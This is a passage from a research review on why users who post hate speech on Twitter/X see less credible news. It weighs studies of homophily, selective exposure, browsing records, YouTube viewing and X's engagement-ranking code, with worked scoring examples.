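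In a follow-up in early 2023, Mosleh, Martel and Rand tested whether people wanted to connect with the person or see the content (*Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, 2024). They followed 3,013 users from accounts that either looked human or openly identified as bots. Both kinds retweeted the same sorts of news outlets, and people in a pretest rated them about equally informative. Shared party raised the follow-back rate by 17.9 percentage points for human-looking accounts but by only 4.7 for bots, so about a quarter of the preference remained when there was no person to befriend. That quarter is selective exposure, and the rest is closer to homophily. The difference between the two kinds of account is less certain in relative terms (p = 0.046), because users followed bots less in general.

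Some of the human-looking accounts were politically neutral. Users followed back their own party's accounts 8.1 points more often than the neutral ones, and the other party's 9.9 points less often, so attraction and avoidance mattered about equally. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* showed that people also sort themselves by blocking accounts from the other party.

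It is unclear how far these results apply to hate speakers. Both experiments recruited people who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, who poorly represent people who see little news. Shared party affiliation is also a much broader bond than shared hatred. Repeating the test with hateful accounts would require researchers to publish hate speech.

Users also find accounts to follow through platform recommendations and their existing contacts. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) audited "Who to Follow", Twitter's panel of suggested accounts. Before the 2022 American midterm elections, they created 20 audit accounts, each of which began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed accounts that Twitter suggested. The other half followed accounts picked at random from those their existing contacts had retweeted, with frequently retweeted accounts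 more likely to be picked. For comparison, Duskin and colleagues also examined 928 real followers of the same candidates.

| First account followed | How the network grew | Followed accounts that leaned the candidate's way | Misleading election tweets, as a share of potential exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Twitter's suggestions | 40.5% | 0.076% |
| Democrat | Contacts' retweets | 51.2% | 0.065% |
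| Democrat | Real followers | 46.7% | 0.11% |
| Republican | Twitter's suggestions | 19.6% | 0.21% |
| Republican | Contacts' retweets | 78.9% | 0.74% |
| Republican | Real followers | 42.5% | 0.62% |

Twitter's suggestions produced less politically uniform networks than retweets did, especially for accounts that started with a Republican. The suggested accounts followed one another more, so these networks were densely connected, like an echo chamber, but politically mixed.

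After their first follow, the accounts that grew through retweets added others at random, yet those that began by following a Republican ended up with networks that were 79 percent right-leaning. So one initial choice can lead to a very uniform network even if the user never again prefers one side. A hate speaker who follows one hostile account and then keeps adding people it retweets could end up in a hostile cluster in the same way.

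The audit is also relevant to the second link because it shows that the choice of accounts to follow can change the supply of misleading posts more than threefold. Real followers of Republicans had nearly as large a share of misleading tweets as the retweet-grown accounts, although far fewer of the accounts they followed leaned right. A large share of misleading tweets therefore did not require a uniform network. Duskin and colleagues did not measure how much credible news the accounts posted.

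The audit accounts never liked or posted anything, so Twitter could base its suggestions on little besides whom they followed, and it mostly suggested popular accounts. A person who regularly likes hateful posts might have received quite different suggestions. Because the audit used only 20 accounts, and Twitter suspended one, early random draws could also have affected the averages considerably. A ranked feed can influence whom people follow, but *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), a later study of the same accounts, found that the politics of the followed accounts often affected a feed's content more than ranking did.

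### Similarity and influence

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) use the example of two friends, Joey and Ian, to show how many explanations fit the same facts. Joey jumps off a bridge, and then Ian jumps too. Ian may have copied Joey. They may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both love roller coasters, which comes from the same appetite for thrills. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Stopping Joey from jumping would stop Ian only if Joey's jump influenced Ian's.

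Shalizi and Thomas prove that data from merely observing a network generally cannot separate influence from homophily when the friends share a trait that nobody measured. The argument has three steps:

1. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to Joey's hidden trait.
2. Because people with similar traits become friends, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's.
3. Ian's trait affects what Ian does next.

Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence. Adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour does not fix this, because that behaviour only partly reveals the trait.

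One-sided friendships can suggest influence where there is only homophily. Some researchers had hoped to use them to tell the two apart. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait should look the same in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with homophily but no influence. In about 77 percent of them, the difference between the two directions had the sign that suggests influence, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from an unbiased test.

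A hidden trait could make it look as if poor news breeds hate. Someone with a long-standing hostility to a minority might first follow accounts that ignore the mainstream press and later post a slur. Tracking people over time does not remove this problem. *Hate begets Hate* (2019) found that new users of Gab were becoming hateful at an increasing rate. They may have become hateful through the influence of people around them, or later arrivals may have been more hostile when they joined.

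A second simulation suggests that hate and poor news could be correlated even if neither causes the other and no hidden trait causes both. Shalizi and Thomas gave each person a fixed trait and a choice decided by a coin flip, and connected people mostly to others with the same trait. At each step, one person almost always copied a neighbour's choice. After a few hundred steps the trait predicted the choice, although it had no effect on what people chose, and in one run the direction of the association reversed over time. If hateful users cluster and people pick up news habits from their contacts, hateful users could by chance end up with less news than others on one platform and more on another. This might partly explain why the findings from Twitter, YouTube and Bluesky disagree.

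Observational studies can still make progress if they measure either everything in the hidden trait that affects behaviour or everything in it that affects whom people follow. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) concludes that this is generally impossible without extremely rich and expensive data. Controls for party and age, which Kim and colleagues lacked, would help but would not measure hostility itself.

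Experiments suggest that hate can spread by influence. Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, pooled two studies and found that seeing hate online increased hate in comments by about half a standard deviation. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.98. It also concerns exposure to hateful posts, not a lack of credible news. Hate speakers who follow hateful accounts could become more hateful because of those posts, even if the lack of credible news has no effect.

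Researchers could test the effect of news itself by paying a randomly chosen half of a group of hate speakers to follow several credible news accounts, then comparing how much hate each half posts.

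## Laboratory, survey and browsing studies: what people choose to read

Experiments, surveys and browsing records can help to show whether taste alone could explain the hate speakers' shortage of credible news.

### Choosing articles in the laboratory

In most experiments on selective exposure, participants give an opinion or make a decision, such as whether a defendant in a mock trial is guilty, and then choose what to read from a list of articles, half of which support their view. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. They found a moderate preference for agreeable information (*d* = 0.36 standard deviations), which they translate into odds of 1.92 to 1. At those odds, someone offered one agreeable and one disagreeable article would pick the agreeable one about 66 percent of the time.

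A preference of that size could produce the gap in percentages. In the earlier example, a control user had 480 credible links and 20 low-credibility ones. If a hate speaker with the same total favoured low-credibility links at odds of 1.92 to 1, 37 of the 500 links would be low-credibility, or 7.4 percent, which is close to Kim and colleagues' median of 7.3 percent. But the hate speaker would have 85 percent more low-credibility links than the control user and only 4 percent fewer credible ones, which is nearly the reverse of what the study found.

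The fit improves if hate speakers also have less news of every kind. Kim and colleagues' totals roughly suggest that they have 29 percent fewer news links, which would give the same person 26 low-credibility links and 329 credible ones. The study could easily have missed a difference between 20 and 26. So taste in sources explains the gap poorly by itself, but fairly well combined with a general shortage of news. Even this calculation favors taste as an explanation, because it assumes that hate speakers find every low-credibility article agreeable and every credible one disagreeable.

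The preference for agreeable information also varies a lot with the circumstances.

| Circumstance | Effect size (*d*) | Opposite circumstance | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue touches lasting values | 0.51 | It does not | 0.24 |
| The participant is closed-minded | 0.69 | The participant is open-minded | 0.11 |
| The participant has little confidence in the view | 0.45 | The participant is confident | 0.23 |
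| The agreeable information comes from experts | 0.41 | It comes from novices | 0.00 |

When disagreeable articles were more useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate, people even preferred them (*d* = −0.39).

Hostility to a minority probably involves lasting values and may often go with closed-mindedness, so hate speakers could have a stronger preference than most people for reading what they agree with. But each figure for closed-mindedness comes from only six groups of participants. Across all the groups, 84 percent were made up of university students, and the preference was nearly twice as strong in the 13 groups with other or mixed participants.

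The zero result for novices is evidence against a simple preference for bad sources. But these experiments rarely tested the choice that matters here, between an agreeable article from a poor source and a disagreeable one from a good source. The agreeable and disagreeable articles nearly always came from equally good sources.

The experiments also don't measure how much news a person reads. Hart and colleagues point out that Nixon's supporters may have paid little attention to reports against him because they paid little attention to news in general. Hate speakers could likewise see little credible news because they read little news of any kind, rather than because they prefer other sources.

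People can also find hostile stories in credible outlets. *Refugees in the media*, a 2019 experiment, offered participants four newspaper headlines, two friendly to refugees and two hostile, and let them read or skip each article. The hostile headlines concerned Islamic State fighters among refugees and a worsening situation on the German-Austrian border, both stories a mainstream newspaper could run. Participants chose nearly equal numbers of articles that supported and challenged their attitudes, with an average difference of about a quarter of an article.

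Survey evidence gives another reason to doubt that prejudice and poor information habits always go together. Greipl, Schmid and Rieger (2026), in *Identity-scaffolded epistemologies*, surveyed 827 German-speaking social media users aged 18 to 30. Those who favoured information from their own online groups were more inclined to believe in conspiracies, but no more hostile to migration. Hostility to migration was associated with political orientation instead. The survey relied on self-reported habits, which may be inaccurate.

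### Visits to untrustworthy websites

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, combined a survey with the web traffic of 2,525 Americans in October and November 2016. About 44 percent visited at least one untrustworthy site, but on average these sites supplied 5.9 percent of the hard-news articles people read. Untrustworthy conservative sites made up 11 percent of the news Donald Trump's supporters read, compared with 0.8 percent for Hillary Clinton's supporters. The fifth of people with the most conservative reading habits made 62 percent of all visits to untrustworthy sites.

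Guess and colleagues found no evidence that visits to untrustworthy sites crowded out other hard news. People who like these sites therefore seem to see more low-credibility articles but no fewer credible ones. Hate speakers on Twitter had the opposite pattern.

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) repeated the analysis with 1,151 people. The proportion who visited an untrustworthy site fell to 26 percent, although the list of such sites had grown from 490 to 1,796. Among the tenth of people with the most conservative reading habits, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). In both years, visitors to untrustworthy sites tended to know more about politics and be more interested in it. They seem to follow the news closely, so they probably had plenty of it available.

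Platforms also contributed to these visits. In 2016, 15.1 percent of visits to untrustworthy articles came within 30 seconds after the reader had been on Facebook, compared with 5.9 percent of visits to hard news. By 2020 the figure for untrustworthy sites had fallen to 5.6 percent. Since the most conservative readers were still visiting these sites in similar proportions, many of them probably did not depend on Facebook to reach them.

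### What Google showed and what people clicked

To separate choice from ranking, researchers need to know what people saw as well as what they clicked. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recruited volunteers who installed a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. The extension saved the Google results shown to 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020.

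| Stage | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results people saw | 2.05% | 0.72% | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Google results people clicked | 2.36% | 2.03% | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All their browsing | 3.03% | 1.86% | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The partisan gap is the difference in political slant between the news of strong Republicans and strong Democrats, on a scale from −1 to 1. It grew at each stage, so people chose more partisan news than Google showed them. Unreliable news was rarer in the results than in what people clicked or visited. The percentages for unreliable news are not quite comparable, because the top row counts a whole page of results as unreliable if even one link led to an unreliable site.

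Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than independents. But once they accounted for demographics and search terms, strong Republicans did not see significantly more of it in their Google results. About 12 percent of participants made 90 percent of the visits to unreliable news in each year studied.

Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices matter more than Google's ranking. Their conclusion is persuasive for Google, but the bottom row of the table includes visits that began with a link in a ranked feed on another platform. Users also tell a search engine what they want, whereas a feed shows them posts they didn't ask for.

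What people type into a search engine can largely determine whether they engage with unreliable sites. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) found that people who searched for an unreliable site by name engaged with an unreliable site 93 percent of the time in one sample and 87 percent in another. For all other searches, the figures were 0.3 and 0.4 percent. Within a given set of results, however, position strongly affects what people choose. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that ranking influenced people's choice of news more than their familiarity with an outlet did.

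### Resentful viewers on YouTube

The closest survey evidence on prejudiced users comes from YouTube. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. A browser extension saved each video page they opened, including the recommendations and whether they subscribed to the channel.

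The researchers also had 2018 survey answers from 851 of these people. Four questions measured racial resentment, for example by asking whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they only tried harder. Two measured hostile sexism, and one of these asked whether women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination.

Chen and colleagues sorted channels using lists from earlier research, journalists and groups that monitor extremism. They classed 290 channels as extremist, including that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Another 322 were "alternative", meaning channels that try to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent of these. The 127 mainstream news channels all belonged to outlets with NewsGuard scores above 60.

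Six percent of participants watched an extremist channel, 15 percent an alternative one and 44 percent mainstream news. A group of 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels.

Hostile sexism was the best predictor of viewing. The statistical model predicts that a person with the lowest possible score watches 0.4 minutes of alternative videos and 0.08 minutes of extremist ones per week, while a person with the highest score watches 383 and 51 minutes. These predictions are fragile because about seven heavy viewers (0.6 percent of 1,181 people) could have shaped the result for extremist channels.

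Racial resentment also predicted viewing when analysed separately, but not after Chen and colleagues controlled for hostile sexism. The two attitudes correlated at 0.84, so their effects are very hard to separate. Feelings towards Jews did not predict viewing at all. This weakens the comparison with the hate speakers on Twitter, 70 percent of whom had targeted Jews.

Hostile sexism did not predict how long people watched mainstream news. As with untrustworthy websites, people with a taste for extreme material seem to have watched more overall without clearly cutting back on credible news.

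Most of this viewing came from people who already subscribed. Subscribers to the channel that posted the video accounted for 61 percent of the views of alternative videos and 55 percent of the views of extremist ones. Including subscribers to other channels of the same type raises these figures to 93 and 85 percent, compared with 62 percent for mainstream news.

Links from outside YouTube led to 52 percent of views of alternative channels and 47 percent of views of extremist ones, only slightly more than the 42 percent for mainstream news. Outside links were thus common for all three types of channel, but their sources differed. Visits to alternative social networks, such as Gab, immediately preceded 9.3 percent of extremist channel views, a large share for such small sites.

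Recommendations seldom introduced people to these channels during the study. Chen and colleagues counted how often someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. About 3 percent of participants did this, and these cases made up 0.01 percent of all video visits. But the platform did recommend similar videos to existing viewers. On extremist videos, 41 percent of recommendations led to other extremist videos. Subscribers to extremist channels were about 3 percent of participants and received 45 percent of all recommendations for extremist videos.

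The study cannot show how these people came to subscribe. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) notes that YouTube's recommendations could have introduced them to the channels earlier. YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend harmful material less often, and the 2020 audience may have formed before then. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) and other studies have tested YouTube with automated accounts, but these cannot show how real viewers began watching such channels.

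### Weak interest in credible news

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) provides some evidence of indifference to mainstream news. The study covers more than 10 million posts from January 2024 that linked to news on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. It compares posts by the same user, so differences in popularity between users cannot explain the results.

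Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites received about 7 percent more likes and reshares than posts by the same user linking to the highest-quality sites. The pattern appeared on all seven platforms and was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so engagement ranking cannot be the whole explanation. The difference came more from weak engagement with popular high-quality outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from strong engagement with low-quality ones.

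This resembles the hate speakers' shortage of credible links, but 7 percent is much smaller than their shortage of roughly 29 percent. Many people may read a newspaper article without liking or sharing it. On X, the only platform with data on views, the relationship between quality and views was a fifth as strong as that between quality and engagement. Mosleh, Allen and Rand also did not test whether hostile users were less interested in good outlets than other people.

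Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and combined surveys with online tracking. They found no statistically significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is good evidence against a large effect on the average user, but much weaker evidence about the few people who account for most visits to untrustworthy sites, because their choices may barely affect an average across all users.

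### Why reviews disagree

Reviews of research on echo chambers reach different conclusions partly because they combine studies of different things. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and democracy. The studies of news exposure, which mostly examined political information online, tended to link digital media with more varied news, although results were mixed. The studies of networks concentrated on social media, especially Twitter, and tended to find clusters of like-minded people.

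A person can belong to a like-minded network online and still read varied news. Someone might follow 300 accounts that share a hostility to Muslims and also visit the BBC's website every morning. A network study would place them in a like-minded cluster, while a browsing study would show a fairly varied news diet. Search engines can add to the variety. *Search engine effects on news consumption* found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than through other routes.

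The studies also cover different people. Browsing panels usually try to represent the general public, most of whom read little extreme material. Many network studies begin with politically active or hateful users, who are more likely to cluster. Greipl and colleagues add that researchers define echo chambers differently and have access to different data.

Hate speakers who have little credible news available to them on Twitter may therefore read an ordinary mix of news elsewhere. Kim and colleagues could not check this because they had no browsing records.

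### The missing evidence on people who post hate

None of these studies identified participants who had posted hate speech. Chen and colleagues came closest by measuring resentment in a survey, but many resentful people never post a slur, and someone who posts one in anger may not score high on a survey. The studies also did not record the social media posts that hate speakers scrolled past, so researchers cannot tell whether hate speakers ignored credible news in their feeds or never received it.

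Ordinary browsing panels are too small to fill this gap. If 1 percent of Americans had posted hate speech, a panel of 1,181 people would include about 12 of them, or fewer if they were reluctant to install tracking software. A panel would need about 59,000 people to include 590 hate speakers, the number in the Twitter comparison.

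## Source code and simulations: how an engagement-ranked feed picks posts

Ranking partly determines whether credible news reaches a hate speaker's feed, and X has published much of its ranking software. The code shows how two users who follow the same accounts could receive different news, but not how often this happens, because X did not release its users' data. Many of the tweets in Kim and colleagues' comparison date from 2019, before X published any of this code, so it can help explain how such ranking works but can't establish what those users received.

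### A feed request, step by step

X assembles the "For You" feed, which users see by default, afresh each time someone opens it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report whose title means "copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", describe the current system. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts the user has recently liked, answered or shared.
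2. It gathers candidates. One component supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another searches the rest of the platform by turning the user and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers lie closest to the user's.
3. It removes duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
4. A neural network estimates how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in each of several ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
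5. The system combines these estimates into one score per post.
6. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, and spreads similar posts apart.
7. After a last check for spam and violent material, it shows the posts with the highest scores.

The score in step 5 is a weighted sum:

*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the estimated probability that the user will react in way *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight X gives that reaction. If a user has an estimated 10 percent chance of liking a post and likes have a weight of 0.5, that chance adds 0.05 to the post's score.

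This sum has no term for hate or credibility. Hate does matter in the filters, because X attaches safety labels to posts, including for insults and incitement to hatred. Antipov reports that some of X's labels keep a post from people who don't follow its author, but followers can still receive it, so a filter of that kind would do little to protect them.

### From the 2023 system to the 2026 one

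Twitter first released its ranking code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes that version. The code gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from followed accounts, and thinned them out with a simple model. A neural network then scored the rest using several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5.

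Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited a later release from 2025, cite an early analysis of the 2023 weights, in which a reply counted 150 times as much as a like if the post's author then engaged with it. This weighting rewards long quarrels as well as friendly conversations. By 2025 the system was gathering about 1,700 candidate posts, and X was using its language model, Grok, for moderation, annotation and ranking.

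In January 2026 X published a new system built on a transformer adapted from Grok-1. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. According to PPC Land, X removed every hand-made feature. The network now uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other reactions to estimate the chance of each of 15 responses. X did not publish the weights for these responses until 13 August. Antipov lists them, and Li and Gao confirm the figures for replies and quotes.

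| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The large negative weights lower a post's score less than their size suggests. X added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not actual reports, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The predicted chance of a report therefore typically subtracts less than half as much from the score as the predicted chance of a like adds.

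The reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5, so a predicted reply now counts as much as 10 predicted likes, down from 27, and as much as 25 predicted visits to an outside link. Someone who opens and reads newspaper articles without liking or replying therefore does little to raise the ranking of the next one, although the system also predicts how long a user will look at a post.

The weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by a practitioner, Mick, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". It also describes new labels for posts written to attract replies. The labels would cancel the points those posts get for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that X had turned this on.

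The move to a transformer may have changed feeds less than the new code suggests. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on the 2023 release, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that data matter much more than code, and that two different models trained on the same behaviour will usually act more alike than two copies of one model trained on different behaviour. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that X no longer needs to write a preference for angry or far-right content into its code, because a model trained on likes and replies will learn that such content gets attention. This is plausible, but Wiedemann had not measured any feeds.

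### Two users, two posts

An example with invented probabilities shows how the sum can differ for two people who follow the same accounts. Alex often replies to hostile posts and Sam seldom does. One account they follow posts a newspaper report on crime figures, and another posts a link to a low-credibility site that blames Muslims for a crime wave. Suppose the network's predictions for Alex and Sam are the same, except that it gives Alex a much higher probability of replying to the hostile post.

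| Reaction | Weight | Newspaper report, Alex or Sam | Hostile post, Sam | Hostile post, Alex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Repost | 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Opening the link | 0.2 | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.029** | **0.015** | **0.200** |

Sam's feed puts the newspaper report first, and Alex's puts the hostile post first by a wide margin. Sam and Alex have the same potential exposure, so ranking produces the whole difference, even though it has no variable for hate or credibility. If Alex did not follow the hostile post's author, the post would still rank first, with a score of 0.75 × 0.200 = 0.150.

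The newspaper report scores 0.029 for both users, but if 60 hostile posts outrank it in Alex's feed, Alex may never scroll far enough to see it. Ranking can therefore reduce the amount of credible news a person sees even if they don't dislike it.

Cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the hostile post's score for Alex only from 8.5 to 6.8 times the newspaper report's. The report would rank above the hostile post only if the reply weight fell below 0.25, half the weight of a like, or if a label cancelled the points for replies.

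Alex might not be a hate speaker. Someone who often argues with racists also replies to hostile posts and would get the same scores. The feed would treat a hate speaker who posts slurs but rarely replies to anyone like Sam. The example therefore depends on two untested assumptions: that people who post hate also reply to hostile posts unusually often, and that those posts link to less credible sources than other posts do.

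### Li and Gao's simulation

Li and Gao argue that the weighted sum itself favours low-credibility news. They divide reactions into quick ones (likes and retweets) and thoughtful ones (replies and quotes). Because the sum adds the two kinds together, enough expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies. At the 2023 weights, raising the predicted probability of a like by 27 percentage points adds as much to a post's score as raising that of a reply by one point.

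This would help low-credibility sources only if they depend more on quick reactions. To check this, Li and Gao drew on 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 American election. They compared 3,116 tweets that linked to low-credibility sites with 6,853 that linked to mainstream outlets and had drawn about as much engagement. On average, replies made up 33 percent of the replies, retweets and quotes on a low-credibility tweet, compared with 46 percent on a mainstream one.

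They then built a small version of X's 2023 ranking network and trained it on the same collection. They gave it 2,500 tweets of each kind, converted each tweet's score into a number of views, and simulated engagement based on those views. Finally, they changed the scoring rule and kept everything else fixed, which nobody outside X can do on the real platform.

Their proposed rule adds a gate. It multiplies a post's score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much of the score comes from expected replies and quotes:

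*S*′ = *S* × σ((*S*ₜ − θ)/*s*)

In this formula, *S*ₜ is the part of the score from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, *s* sets how abruptly the gate opens, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, and one well above it keeps nearly all. A post far below the threshold loses nearly all of its score, even if the network predicts many likes.

Setting the threshold at 1 reduced the low-credibility tweets' share of all views by a relative 5 percent, and setting it at 2 reduced the share by a relative 8 percent. Li and Gao's figures imply that the stricter threshold lowered the share from about 44 percent to about 40. They also tried changing the weights instead, but 74 percent of the 2,083 sets they tested helped low-credibility tweets relative to credible ones. X's 2026 weights made no significant difference.

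The gate widens the difference in views between low-credibility and credible tweets, though Li and Gao misleadingly describe it as narrowing a gap. They define the gap as the average views of low-credibility tweets minus those of credible tweets, and count any decrease as narrowing. But low-credibility tweets already averaged about a third as many views as credible ones on the real platform, probably in part because large news organisations have many followers, and the simulation gave a similar ratio. Putting them further behind may be desirable, but the simulation shows only that low-credibility news would do somewhat worse under a different formula, not that it gets more views than credible news under X's.

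The gate also left the highest-scoring tenth of tweets unchanged, along with at least 98 percent of the highest-scoring fifth. Most changes came in the middle of the ranking, which fewer people scroll down to.

A more basic limit for studying hate speakers is that the simulation doesn't model individual readers. The network's 18 inputs describe the author, the tweet and the time of day, so each tweet gets one score and every reader would get the same ranking. The simulation can suggest how a formula treats low-credibility sources in general, but it can't show whether ranking sends more of them to people who post hate.

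### When the thoughtful replies are angry

Li and Gao count every reply as thoughtful because writing one takes more effort than liking a tweet, though typing a slur takes some effort too. They repeated the analysis with four ways of dividing reactions into quick and thoughtful, and the gate held back low-credibility tweets each time. But all four sorted reactions by type, so none separated calm replies from furious ones.

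Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate did not demote misleading tweets more than the rest. They also examined 851 tweets that had Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write. Users had rated 805 of these tweets as misleading in their notes. The tweets with notes depended less on likes and retweets than similar tweets without notes, so the gate would have demoted them slightly less. One would expect this if misleading claims start arguments. Li and Gao accept that the gate does not detect misinformation.

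In a personalised feed, the gate is meant to reward reflection but could show a quarrelsome user even more hostile posts. Suppose X applied it to Alex with a threshold of 0.1 and *s* set to 0.05, values chosen to suit the invented scores. Expected replies contribute 0.2 to the hostile post's score, so the post keeps 88 percent of its score. They contribute only 0.02 to the newspaper report's score, so the report keeps 17 percent. The hostile post's score is about 7 times the report's before the gate and about 36 times after it.

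To address this, Li and Gao added a second gate that uses the text of the post. They trained a simple classifier on the 400 rated tweets and gave it a small weight. Misleading tweets then fell significantly further than others, and the first gate kept most of its effect. With so few training examples, this is only a proof of concept, but it shows that a ranking system needs some information about content to respond to it.

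### Recommendations from similar users

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people who have acted similarly. Suppose Alex and 200 other users replied to the same three posts. If 60 of those 200 also shared an article from a low-credibility site, the system will treat that article as a promising candidate for Alex, without needing any information about what it says. X uses the same principle to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, learning from reactions which users and posts belong near each other.

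Such a system would probably send misinformation mainly to people who have engaged with it before, since they most resemble the people who engage with it now. How much it sends depends on the method. Li and Gao cite simulations by Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), among others, that compare how different kinds of recommender spread misinformation. Li and Gao note that this work compares whole algorithms with simple baselines and does not isolate which part of an algorithm is responsible for the spread.

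The same principle limits the effect of other people's complaints. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If a thousand opponents of racism report a hateful post, their reports help the system predict that people like them will dislike it, but may be of very little help in predicting whether Alex would.

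Simulations of collaborative filtering often show users drifting towards extreme material. Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) argued that this drift overstates what people consume, a problem they call the amplification paradox. The overstatement comes from how simulated users choose. If 2 of every 10 recommendations are extreme and a simulated user picks at random, the chance of opening at least one extreme item in 10 choices is 89 percent. For a person who dislikes such material and picks it one time in 100, the chance in 10 choices is about 10 percent. The system would also recommend less of it to someone who rarely picked it.

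This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that recommendations seldom introduced people to extremist channels on YouTube. It is less reassuring about hate speakers, because a simulated user who picks at random understates the exposure of someone who wants hostile posts and chooses them 6 times in 10, and that exposure grows as the system learns. The result therefore depends heavily on the tastes that designers give the simulated users. Researchers can use a simulation to find out what a given taste and formula would produce, but they need records of real choices to know which tastes people have, and real feeds to know how much ranking adds to exposure.

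### Adding credibility to the ranking

Other researchers have tested recommenders that take credibility into account. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generate What You Can Trust*, built one that learns from both users' past choices and labels that mark each item as credible or not. They argue that deleting false items from the training data would waste information, because a person who reads false health stories still reveals an interest in health.

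The system describes each item with four codes, ordered from broad topic to fine detail. When it learns from an item labelled as not credible, it ignores or gives less weight to the last code, where its designers expect most of the signs of falsehood to be, and keeps the other three. The aim is to recommend accurate items on the subjects a person likes.

Cai and colleagues tested their system on three datasets of past user behaviour. They hid the next item each user had chosen and checked whether it appeared among the system's top five suggestions. The table compares the stricter version of their system with an ordinary recommender of similar design.

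| Collection | Credible share of all items | Credible share of top five, ordinary | Credible share of top five, strict | Next choice in top five, ordinary | Next choice in top five, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political news | 49.7% | 88.9% | 99.6% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Celebrity news | 71.3% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| Mental health videos | 89.1% | 91.2% | 95.8% | 19.5% | 22.0% |

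Credibility rose in all three collections, with little or no loss of accuracy. The ordinary recommender's suggestions were also more credible than the pool of items it chose from, so learning from past choices does not automatically favour falsehood, at least for the average user. Cai and colleagues do not report separate results for people who had mostly chosen false items, the users most like the hate speakers. The political collection also had only 616 items, all already labelled, whereas X must rank new posts within minutes.

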